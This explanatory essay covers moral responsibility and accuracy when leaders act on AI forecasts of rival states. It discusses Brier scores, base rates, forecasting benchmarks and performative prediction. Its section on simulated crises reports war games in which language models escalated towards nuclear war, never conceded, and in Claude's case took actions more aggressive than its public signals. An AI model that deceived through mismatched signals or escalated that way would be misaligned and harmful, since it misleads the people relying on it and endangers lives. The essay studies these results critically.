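# Moral responsibility when leaders act on AI forecasts of adversaries and crises

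## Forecasts, decisions and moral responsibility

Governments have always tried to estimate what their rivals will do, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help. A strategic forecast is an estimate, made to inform a national decision, of what another state or armed group will do or whether a crisis will occur. When a leader mobilises, threatens or goes to war on the basis of a forecast produced by software, the question is who deserves the praise or blame for what follows. Philosophers, lawyers, statisticians and scholars of international relations have each worked on parts of that question, but the literature that addresses it directly is recent. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller expect AI to shape such decisions more and more directly, but concede that this is still informed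 speculation.

### A two-week warning

Suppose a rival state has moved armoured brigades towards a shared border. An intelligence chief tells the head of government that an AI system, working from satellite images, intercepted messages and fuel shipments, gives a 70% chance of an attack within two weeks. The leader can wait and use the time for diplomacy and collecting more intelligence. The leader can mobilise by calling up reserves and moving troops forward, which is very expensive and fully visible to the rival. Or the leader can strike first, which might weaken the attack but would certainly start a war. If the leader waits and the attack comes, people will die whom earlier action might have saved. A first strike, though, might start a war with a state that was not going to attack.

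The number is less definite than it sounds. Somebody has to decide what counts as an attack (a full invasion, or one night of shelling?), and the estimate also depends on what the leader's own side is assumed to do during the fortnight. A 70% chance of attack if nothing changes is a different estimate from a 70% chance if the government mobilises tomorrow. A leader who sees only a single figure on a briefing slide has to guess which one it is.

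Two leaders could accept the same 70% forecast and choose differently. One might strike first because the capital lies forty kilometres from the border, while the other might wait because the rival has nuclear weapons. Software that recommends a strike, rather than only forecasting, has to weigh the lives lost by waiting against the lives lost by acting, and a person either chose those weights or let the training data set them.

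Decision-support systems are software that gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations but does not itself act. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, while engineers now train them on large bodies of data. The paper places these systems on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making by the American colonel John Boyd. Forecasts belong to the orient stage of the loop, while ranked lists of options are also part of the decide stage.

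An automated response goes further by removing the final human decision. Erskine and Miller give as examples software that responds to a cyber attack on its own and unmanned submarines whose encounter escalates without either government intending it. If the leader's country had wired the forecast to a missile battery that launched at anything above 65%, nobody would decide on the day whether to wait or strike, although someone would have set that threshold beforehand. The two-week case has a human in the loop, because no action follows from the machine's output until a person decides on it.

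### From sensor to leader

Many people handle a forecast before it reaches the leader. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the British process. Government sets requirements for information, agencies collect it, assessment staff combine all the sources and add their own judgement, and the finished assessment goes to ministers and senior officials. AI can be used during collection or assessment.

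*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) sorts AI tasks by the seniority of the person who would otherwise do them. Junior staff identify vehicles in an image, trained analysts look for patterns in enemy movements, and senior analysts set out probable scenarios and perhaps courses of action. The two-week case may involve all three levels. One model might count tanks, a second might compare their movement with past exercises, and a third might turn that comparison into a probability. An error in the count would then affect the final 70% forecast, and no one could detect it from that figure alone.

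Müller and colleagues also discuss integrators, whom the usual picture of a programmer and a president leaves out. These are the staff who fit a system into an existing organisation, explaining the model to its users and the users' needs to its developers. If the developers trained the model before the rival changed its pattern of exercises, an integrator may be the only person in a position to notice that this matters. According to Hughes and colleagues, the body that writes an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it, and its analysts must allow for those limits in their conclusions. The decision-makers in their research had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes. By that reasoning, the leader should find the tank count more persuasive than the 70% figure, which depends on an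 interpretation of why the tanks are there.

The CIA has started using AI at the assessment stage. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis promised analysts AI assistants, which he expects to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and added that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That assurance is hard to reconcile with the report, which the agency produced with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

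The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller think rival bodies will probably build rival forecasting systems. A leader might then receive a forecast of 70% from one agency and 35% from another, or a single figure that is a compromise between them.

### What 70% means

If a forecast gives a 70% chance of attack within a fortnight and no attack comes, that alone does not make the forecast wrong, since it left a 30% chance of no attack. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. One defeat cannot show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. A long run of forecasts, however, can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events that a well-calibrated system puts at 70%, about 70% happen.

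The common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose that three systems each issued a forecast for the same ten border crises, seven of which ended in an attack.

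| System | Forecasts issued | Attacks that followed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, ten times | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| B | 90%, ten times | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |
| C | 100%, five times; 40%, five times | 5 of 5; 2 of 5 | 0.12 |

System A's score comes from seven errors of 0.3 and three of 0.7, so (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. System B is overconfident and scores no better than a forecast of 50% every time. A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C is much more useful to a leader because it separates the certain attacks from the doubtful ones. This quality is called resolution. *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on confidence judgements, gives a formula that splits the score into the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. The variance here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every system. Poor calibration adds 0.04 to B's score, and resolution subtracts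 0.09 from C's. A vendor could truthfully describe System A as perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts don't distinguish one crisis from another.

Brier (1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to report something other than what they believed. (His original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figures.) Someone who believes that the chance is *p* but reports *f* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. An analyst who believes 70% but reports 90%, so that nobody can accuse the agency of missing an attack, should expect 0.25 instead of 0.21, but this discourages exaggeration only if somebody keeps the scores.

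Friedman surveyed nearly 2,000 security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and found them overconfident. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They also tended to judge statements true. When Friedman put a question to one group and its logical opposite to another, the average answers added up to 110%. These were quick survey responses, mostly about present facts, so they measure intuition and not the considered work of an intelligence agency. Still, advisers who brief leaders on forecasts may rely on intuition too, and a bias towards yes could lead them to overestimate the chance that a rival will attack.

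The method is hard to apply to decisions about war, because wars are rare and governments classify the judgements that matter most. Some decisions also destroy the evidence needed to check the forecast. Müller and colleagues observe that when a leader orders a pre-emptive strike based on an AI reading of troop movements, the reading is nearly impossible to falsify. After the strike, nobody will learn whether the rival would have crossed the border.

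### Kinds of responsibility

A person is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over the act and was suitably aware of what it involved (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

The leader in the two-week case seems to have control, with three options open and no one forcing the choice. That would not be so if a general had already launched the strike. Whether the leader knows enough to be responsible is harder to judge. The encyclopedia entry lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. A leader who strikes on a 70% forecast knows that this is a strike, that it will kill people and that waiting was possible. The leader also knows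 from the forecast that there is a 30% chance that no attack was coming. A leader who understood the forecast therefore cannot claim not to have known that the strike might be a mistake.

The leader may not know that the system has never faced a crisis like this one, or that its past 70% warnings came true only half the time. Ignorance often excuses, but most philosophers deny that it fully excuses people who are at fault for being ignorant, such as a leader who skipped a briefing on error rates. Philosophers disagree about when someone is at fault in this way. On a strict view, the leader is to blame for skipping the briefing only if they knew at the time that skipping it was wrong, or can be blamed for an earlier choice that led to their not knowing. Others say it is enough that the leader could have known better. The strict view would excuse many careless people, and might easily excuse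 a busy head of government.

The word "responsibility" has several other senses, including causal responsibility. Suppose the leader strikes, and the rival turns out to have been holding an exercise. A technician had loaded an out-of-date list of the rival's barracks, which raised the estimate from 40% to 70%. The technician is causally responsible, because there would have been no war without the mistake, but is not necessarily to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. The technician may be in the same position, unless the manual warned about old lists.

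The head of the assessment staff had a duty to test the system. This is role responsibility, an obligation that comes with a job and exists before anything goes wrong. Someone who tested the system conscientiously and still missed the flaw has met that obligation.

Legal liability depends on laws and treaties, and in international law it often falls on the state. Erskine and Miller describe legal scholar Ashley Deeks's work on the standard of care a state must have met to avoid international responsibility when its autonomous system mistakenly starts a war. A state could owe reparations even if every official acted reasonably, and a leader who deserves blame could escape conviction because no court has jurisdiction.

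Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose sanctions. After the strike, a parliamentary inquiry might ask the leader why 70% was enough, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry examined the government's reasons for the 2003 invasion. Such inquiries depend on minutes and memoranda, and if the reasoning took place inside a model, the leader may have little to produce except the forecast. Accountability also differs from blame, since a leader who chose well on bad information owes an explanation but may deserve no blame. It is also possible that a leader who does deserve blame may never face anyone entitled to demand an explanation.

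### Starting a war and fighting one

All of this concerns the resort to force, the decision whether and when to begin or join a war. The ethics of war treats that decision (*jus ad bellum*), such as a leader's choice to strike first, separately from the conduct of war (*jus in bello*), such as an officer's choice of which fuel depot to bomb. International law draws a similar line. The two judgments are independent, so an army can scrupulously spare civilians in a war that its government had no right to start.

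Erskine and Miller point out that most of the debate about military AI has concerned officers' decisions, particularly those involving autonomous weapons and the software that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. Findings about how officers treat such recommendations may partly apply to leaders. But an officer may handle hundreds of recommendations, and investigators can sometimes inspect a target afterwards to see what was there, whereas a head of government may have to decide whether to act on a forecast of a crisis only once in a career.

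### Two worries

One worry about that choice is that so many people will share responsibility for the war that nobody answers for it. The leader relied on the assessment staff, who relied on the vendor's tests, which relied on somebody else's data, and perhaps each fell only a little short. Philosophers call the possible result a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, could make matters worse. Erskine and Miller have a slightly different fear, that leaders who mistake software for a reasoning adviser will try to hand it a responsibility that is still theirs. Those leaders would still be to blame, but they and everyone else might fail to recognise it.

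The other worry is that the forecast may help to cause what it predicts. Suppose the leader hears 70% and mobilises. The rival, which had not yet decided whether to invade, sees reserves moving towards the border, concludes that it is about to be attacked, and invades on the ninth day. The forecast now looks accurate and the system's record improves, even though the invasion was partly a response to the mobilisation. If the leader could have foreseen that response, the leader may share responsibility for the invasion.

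## How well AI predicts what an adversary will do

The weight a leader should give a 70% forecast depends on how often similar forecasts have come true. Wars between states are too rare for AI to have much of a record of predicting them, so most of the evidence comes from easier problems: deaths in civil wars, insurgent raids, questions on forecasting websites and simulated crises.

Developers build forecasting systems in three main ways. Statistical models use records of past conflicts, such as monthly death counts, to estimate what usually follows conditions like today's. Fusion systems combine live sources, including satellite images, financial transactions and news, and raise an alarm when enough of them look unusual. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, process text and generate a probability in response to a question. The system in the two-week case is a fusion system,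 though its owners might use a language model to turn the tank counts and intercepted messages into a single figure.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, links how far ahead a model can look to what it predicts. Scores for a country's political instability may cover years. Forecasts of how an expected event, such as an election, will turn out cover weeks or months, and predictions of where something will happen usually cover a week or less. A leader who asks whether a rival will invade within two weeks wants the precision of a short-range model, but for an event that may never happen.

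### Forecasts from past conflicts

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflicts that involve a government. It covers every country and, for Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 kilometres across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the monthly death count is zero in 87% of cases for countries and 99% for squares, so a model can be right that often by predicting no deaths anywhere.

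In an earlier ViEWS competition, teams tried to predict changes in the number of deaths. Most of their models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change, and even sophisticated ones tended to miss new conflicts in places that had been peaceful. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that combining the models produced a significantly better forecast than the average individual model, which is easier than beating the no-change rule.

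Averages also give poor warning of unlikely disasters. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the second should worry a government. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked competitors forecasting the year from July 2024 to give probabilities for a range of possible death counts.

False alarms are a problem too. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. ViEWS predicted that 19 map squares would each have more than seven deaths, but only seven did. ShapeFinder, the model the paper introduces, predicted eight such squares. The developers of a rival model chose this example, so it doesn't show how common overprediction is.

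ViEWS gives its modellers about a hundred variables besides past deaths. The missed outbreaks suggest that these variables aren't enough to predict violence where there has been none before, as on a quiet border between two states.

### Raven Sentry's 70%

In October 2019, American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began building a system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. According to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*, the officers had help from Silicon Valley. They trained a neural network on three declassified databases of past attacks and connected it to 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news and other public reports. Political or military gatherings and movement along old infiltration routes counted towards a warning. So did the weather, since attacks were more likely when it was dry, warmer than 4°C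 and fairly dark. A warning usually required several anomalies, and analysts then used spy satellites or intercepted communications to look more closely.

By October 2020 the system was 70% accurate, about as good as human analysts but much faster, according to Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the project. The Decoder doesn't define accuracy, and the figure could mean very different things. Suppose the system covered 1,000 district-weeks (one district for one week each), with attacks in 50 of them, and it warned of 35 of those attacks and gave 285 false warnings. It would have detected 70% of the attacks, but only 11% of its warnings would have come before an attack. It would also have been right in 70% of all district-weeks, counting the 665 quiet ones in which it gave no warning, while a system that never gave a warning would have been right in 95%.

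If 70% of Raven Sentry's warnings came before real attacks, it was much better than the system in this example. However, a warning that led troops to prevent an attack would look like a false alarm. Even a system with many false alarms might have been useful in Afghanistan, where a wrong warning wasted some satellite time, but the consequences are far worse when a head of government mobilises on a wrong warning.

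Spahr's team also found that some of the insurgents' attacks matched attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s in location, time of year and weapons. Few states have invaded the same neighbour often enough to leave a similar pattern.

### What an alarm means

The meaning of an alarm depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the system is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival will attack in any given fortnight. A system detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the fortnights without one. Over 10,000 such fortnights, the results would be:

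| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, only 90 come before an attack, which is about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

chance of attack after an alarm = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The alarm is still valuable, because the estimated chance of an attack rises fifteenfold when it sounds and falls to about 0.1% when it doesn't. But a leader who assumes that an alarm means a 90% chance of attack, because the system detects 90% of attacks, is making a serious mistake.

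If other evidence had already raised the chance of attack to 20%, the same alarm would raise it to 82%. But the leader must be careful not to count evidence twice. If the brigades on the border both raised the chance to 20% and set off the alarm, the alarm adds much less than that. A second alarm from an equally good, fully independent system would raise the original 15% to 77%, but one from an agency that uses the same satellite images might add almost nothing.

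The 90% detection rate is also uncertain. If a system caught nine of ten past attacks, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and few governments have even ten comparable attacks to test it on.

### Single successes

Rhombus Power, an American company, says its Guardian platform foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023), its founder, Anshu Roy, says the company processed years' worth of data in late 2021, down to local business transactions. According to a photo caption in BTA's *Intelligence Embracing AI* (2024), the forecast put the likelihood of an invasion at 80% four months before it happened.

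An outsider can confirm that Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but to judge the forecast they would need a dated copy, the exact event it referred to (a full-scale invasion, or any attack?) and a list of the company's other warnings. A company that gave an 80% chance to each of ten invasions, only one of which happened, could also say it had predicted the invasion of Ukraine. It would also help to know what the software added, since by November 2021 American officials were already warning allies about a possible invasion.

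The chatbot Grok had a similar success in 2026, when it correctly predicted that the US and Israel would strike Iran on 28 February. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots when the strikes would come and published their answers on 25 February. ChatGPT answered 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. Together the four answers covered seven days, so if the strikes were certain to come within a fortnight and every day was equally likely, there was a 50% chance that one of the chatbots would be right by luck.

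### The position in April 2025

Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They based this on three years of published research, an evaluation of commercial AI tools, and interviews with officials, academics and companies. They still mention Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power as signs of what AI could offer.

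One of their two reasons was a shortage of data. Meteorologists can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but major geopolitical events are rare and more varied. Researchers have not recorded past conflicts systematically, and in some regions nobody collects the data.

The other reason was that wars and revolutions can depend on individuals' choices. A leader may act on impulse or hide their intentions, and no agency would have thought to track the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Better records would help less with this problem than with the shortage of data. In the two-week case, the rival has not yet decided whether to invade, so even perfect surveillance could not reveal its decision.

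Balakrishnan and colleagues thought AI would be more useful for tracking the conditions that make conflict likely, and for setting out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens. They also expected it to improve quickly, and language models have improved greatly since then.

### Language models and expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically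 indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

ForecastBench takes some questions from data series, including counts of violent events, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the data-series questions. Market questions more often concern unusual, one-off events, so they are more like the questions leaders face in a decision about war. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

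Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AI systems are competing against an old result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which no entrant, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten as of 11 August. An analyst assessing a secret troop movement has no market price to start from.

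Metaculus, a forecasting platform, found a similarly close result in a tournament from January to April 2026, which compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero would be a tie (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

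By mid-2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as well as expert humans across a mix of subjects. These contests don't show whether that is true of wars and crises. Metaculus's analysis gives no separate score for its geopolitical questions, and ForecastBench mixes conflict with subjects such as finance. Given how quickly the gap closed, systems in use at the end of 2026 are probably better than these results suggest. Even systems that fall short of superforecasters could do better than the security officials in Friedman's survey, although those officials answered different questions.

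Older models did poorly on a test that covered only conflict. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models from 2024 whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the following month. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from heavily covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023.

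A simple regression that used eleven measures of recent violence, and no country names, did better than either language model. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching escalations and avoiding false alarms, was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. The comparison is unfair to the language models because they had no recent data, but their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17 when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts. Newer systems that search the news may well avoid this failure, but it is still worth testing for, because a forecast based on a country's reputation will not change when the situation there does.

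Another weakness of tests on past events is that information about the outcomes can leak into them. Some researchers claim to have matched superforecasters on questions that had already been resolved, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from Metaculus, warns that such leaks are common. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided much of this problem by studying the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next.

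On 27 February, the day before the strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers treated the American military build-up as too large to reverse without a loss of credibility. GPT-5.4's answers gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and treated the build-up as leverage. Gemini 3.1 Flash's answers described preparation for a real campaign when the question was about strikes, but called a negotiated outcome the most likely when the question was about diplomacy. A leader who asked only one of these questions could easily miss the inconsistency, which is similar to one Friedman found among security officials.

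Overall, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling. Li and colleagues wrote their questions after the war had begun, which made the task easier. They asked whether Iran might disrupt shipping or attack Gulf states, which pointed the models to possibilities that an analyst in February would have had to think of unaided.

### Simulated crises

A government could also produce a forecast by having a language model play the rival. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Payne scored actions on a scale that rises to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

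Claude's forecasts were wrong by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These are significant errors, although Payne considers the models generally accurate. Major conventional operations score 80 on the scale and nuclear signalling scores 125. Because the gap is only 45 points, someone relying on a forecast that is wrong by 85 could expect a tank offensive and face a nuclear alert.

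The worst mistakes came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when there was no deadline and lost all of those games against the other models, but under a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. On the final turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war. A leader could make the same mistake about a rival whose previous mobilisations had all been exercises.

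No humans played these games, so the results can't show how well models predict people, but they do give reason to doubt that models behave like people. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. Human leaders sometimes make concessions. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

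Payne also describes an earlier study that did include people, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. The last failure is especially damaging for forecasting, because a leader needs to know what a particular rival will do.

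A government that used one of these models to play its rival might therefore overestimate the danger of attack. But when GPT-5.2 forecast its opponents' actions in Payne's games, it tended to underestimate their aggression. Adjusting every forecast in the same direction would not correct both errors.

### Adversaries who know the system

An AI system that has predicted an adversary well may become less accurate once the adversary learns how it works. The Decoder reports that Spahr expects America's enemies to trick AI systems and corrupt their data, just as Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to obscure the view from American aircraft.

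A rival could hide its preparations. If that reduced the detection rate in the earlier example from 90% to 30%, the chance of an attack when there was no alarm would rise from about 0.1% to 0.7%. The leader would still feel safe, with no way of knowing that the danger had grown. Alternatively, the rival could cause false alarms by moving fuel and calling up reservists for frequent exercises. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20%, an alarm would mean only a 4% chance of attack. The leader might reasonably start to ignore the alarms, which would give the rival an opportunity to attack.

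Claude used a related tactic in Payne's games. Its actions matched its public signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation they were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents had a record of this behaviour but did not adapt.

Some evidence is much easier to fake than other evidence. Moving an armoured brigade takes fuel, vehicles and thousands of soldiers, while flooding social media with false posts takes few resources. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using data from dating apps to map troop movements, but they also cite a news report that Russia and Ukraine were using fake dating profiles to trick soldiers into revealing information. Fake profiles could just as easily make soldiers appear to be where they are not. A fusion system offers some protection because a rival has to fake several sources consistently, but only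 if the system doesn't rely too heavily on easily faked sources.

Language models that read the news have a similar weakness. Reports of progress in Geneva led GPT-5.4 to put more weight on diplomacy the day before the strikes on Iran. Those reports may have been sincere, but a government that wanted to mislead such a model could give journalists encouraging statements. A system is harder to deceive when its sources are secret, but outsiders then have more trouble checking its record, as with Rhombus Power.

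### What American forces use

Most of the public evidence about American military AI concerns targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a July report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the spread of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, with little success. By 2022, 20 people could use it to do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations in a region or field of warfare, had licences. According to media reports, it was also central to the rapid targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

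Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that systems of this kind combine many kinds of data, generate information for particular users and let those users create their own displays. They also automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision, share information across a force and connect to existing military software. In one example, which comes close to a strategic forecast, a system could alert a senior commander to unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest ways to deter it. The report offers this as an illustration of a possible use. The public evidence of Maven's success, that 20 people could do the work of 2,000, shows that the software saves labour, but it is not evidence that the software can predict a rival's decisions.

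Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about current uses of AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco study two cases, ammunition supply and the planning of air operations, and find that the main obstacle to wider use in both is access to data. Individual units keep much of this data in slides and their own spreadsheets. If American forces have trouble collecting figures on their own ammunition, their data on a rival's army probably has larger gaps.

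## How a forecast can change the event it predicts

A leader's response to a forecast can change what the rival does next, so better data would not solve every problem with strategic forecasts. A forecast is performative if announcing or using it changes the probability of the event it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the event more likely and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

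A forecast of war could help cause the war or prevent it. In the two-week case, mobilising might provoke the rival, while offering talks might satisfy it.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to his 1928 thesis. A forecast with enough authority would change what people bought and sold, and so change the economy it described. Morgenstern believed that predictions about society in general had this flaw, unlike predictions about nature.

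The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". His best-known example is a sound bank that becomes insolvent because customers believe a rumour that it already is and rush to withdraw their money.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, offered a reply to Morgenstern. Simon studied election forecasts, which might draw voters towards the favourite or the underdog, while Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. They argued that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions and still be right. Write *R*(*f*) for the probability of an event once a forecast *f* has been issued and acted on. A correct forecast is then a fixed point, a forecast for which

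*R*(*f*) = *f*

To prove this, suppose also that *R* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting probability jump. At a forecast of 0%, the resulting probability cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100%, it cannot be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

The continuity condition is hard to meet in decisions about war, because a leader who mobilises at 50% responds very differently to forecasts of 49% and 51%. The proof also gives no method for finding a fixed point, and there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of the three forecasts would be correct if published, but depositors would much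 prefer 10%.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. A classified forecast is not private in this sense if a leader mobilises because of it.

### Stable and optimal models

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Developers usually assume that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, whatever it predicts. The framework drops that assumption and introduces a distribution map, *D*(θ), which gives the pattern of events that follows once people use a model with settings θ. For example, a bank that charges more interest to customers its model rates as risky makes some of them more likely to default, so the pattern of defaults depends partly on which model the bank uses.

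Let Risk(θ, *D*) be the average error of model θ on events drawn from *D*. Performative risk is a model's average error on the events that follow from its own use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ))

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the events that followed from using θₛ:

Risk(θₛ, *D*(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θₛ)) for every θ

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

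Risk(θₒ, *D*(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) for every θ

The formulas differ only in the last term. A model is stable if no alternative would do better on the events that the model produced, and optimal if no alternative would do better on the events that the alternative itself would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data never contradict the model.

A model's owner can check stability using the data the model generates. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to check, because the owner must know what would have followed from every other model. A government would need to know how the rival would have behaved if the leader had received a different forecast.

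### A forecast that brings war

Suppose a leader mobilises whenever the forecast chance of war is 30% or higher, and that mobilising provokes the rival, raising the actual chance of war from 5% to 98%. The last column below gives each forecast's expected squared error, which is the Brier score it would average over many such crises.

| Forecast | Leader's response | Chance of war | Expected squared error |
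|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waits | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | Waits | 5% | 0.0700 |
| 40% | Mobilises | 98% | 0.3560 |
| 98% | Mobilises | 98% | 0.0196 |

Forecasts of 5% and 98% are both fixed points and perfectly calibrated. Someone checking a long series of 98% forecasts would have no reason to suspect that most of those wars were avoidable.

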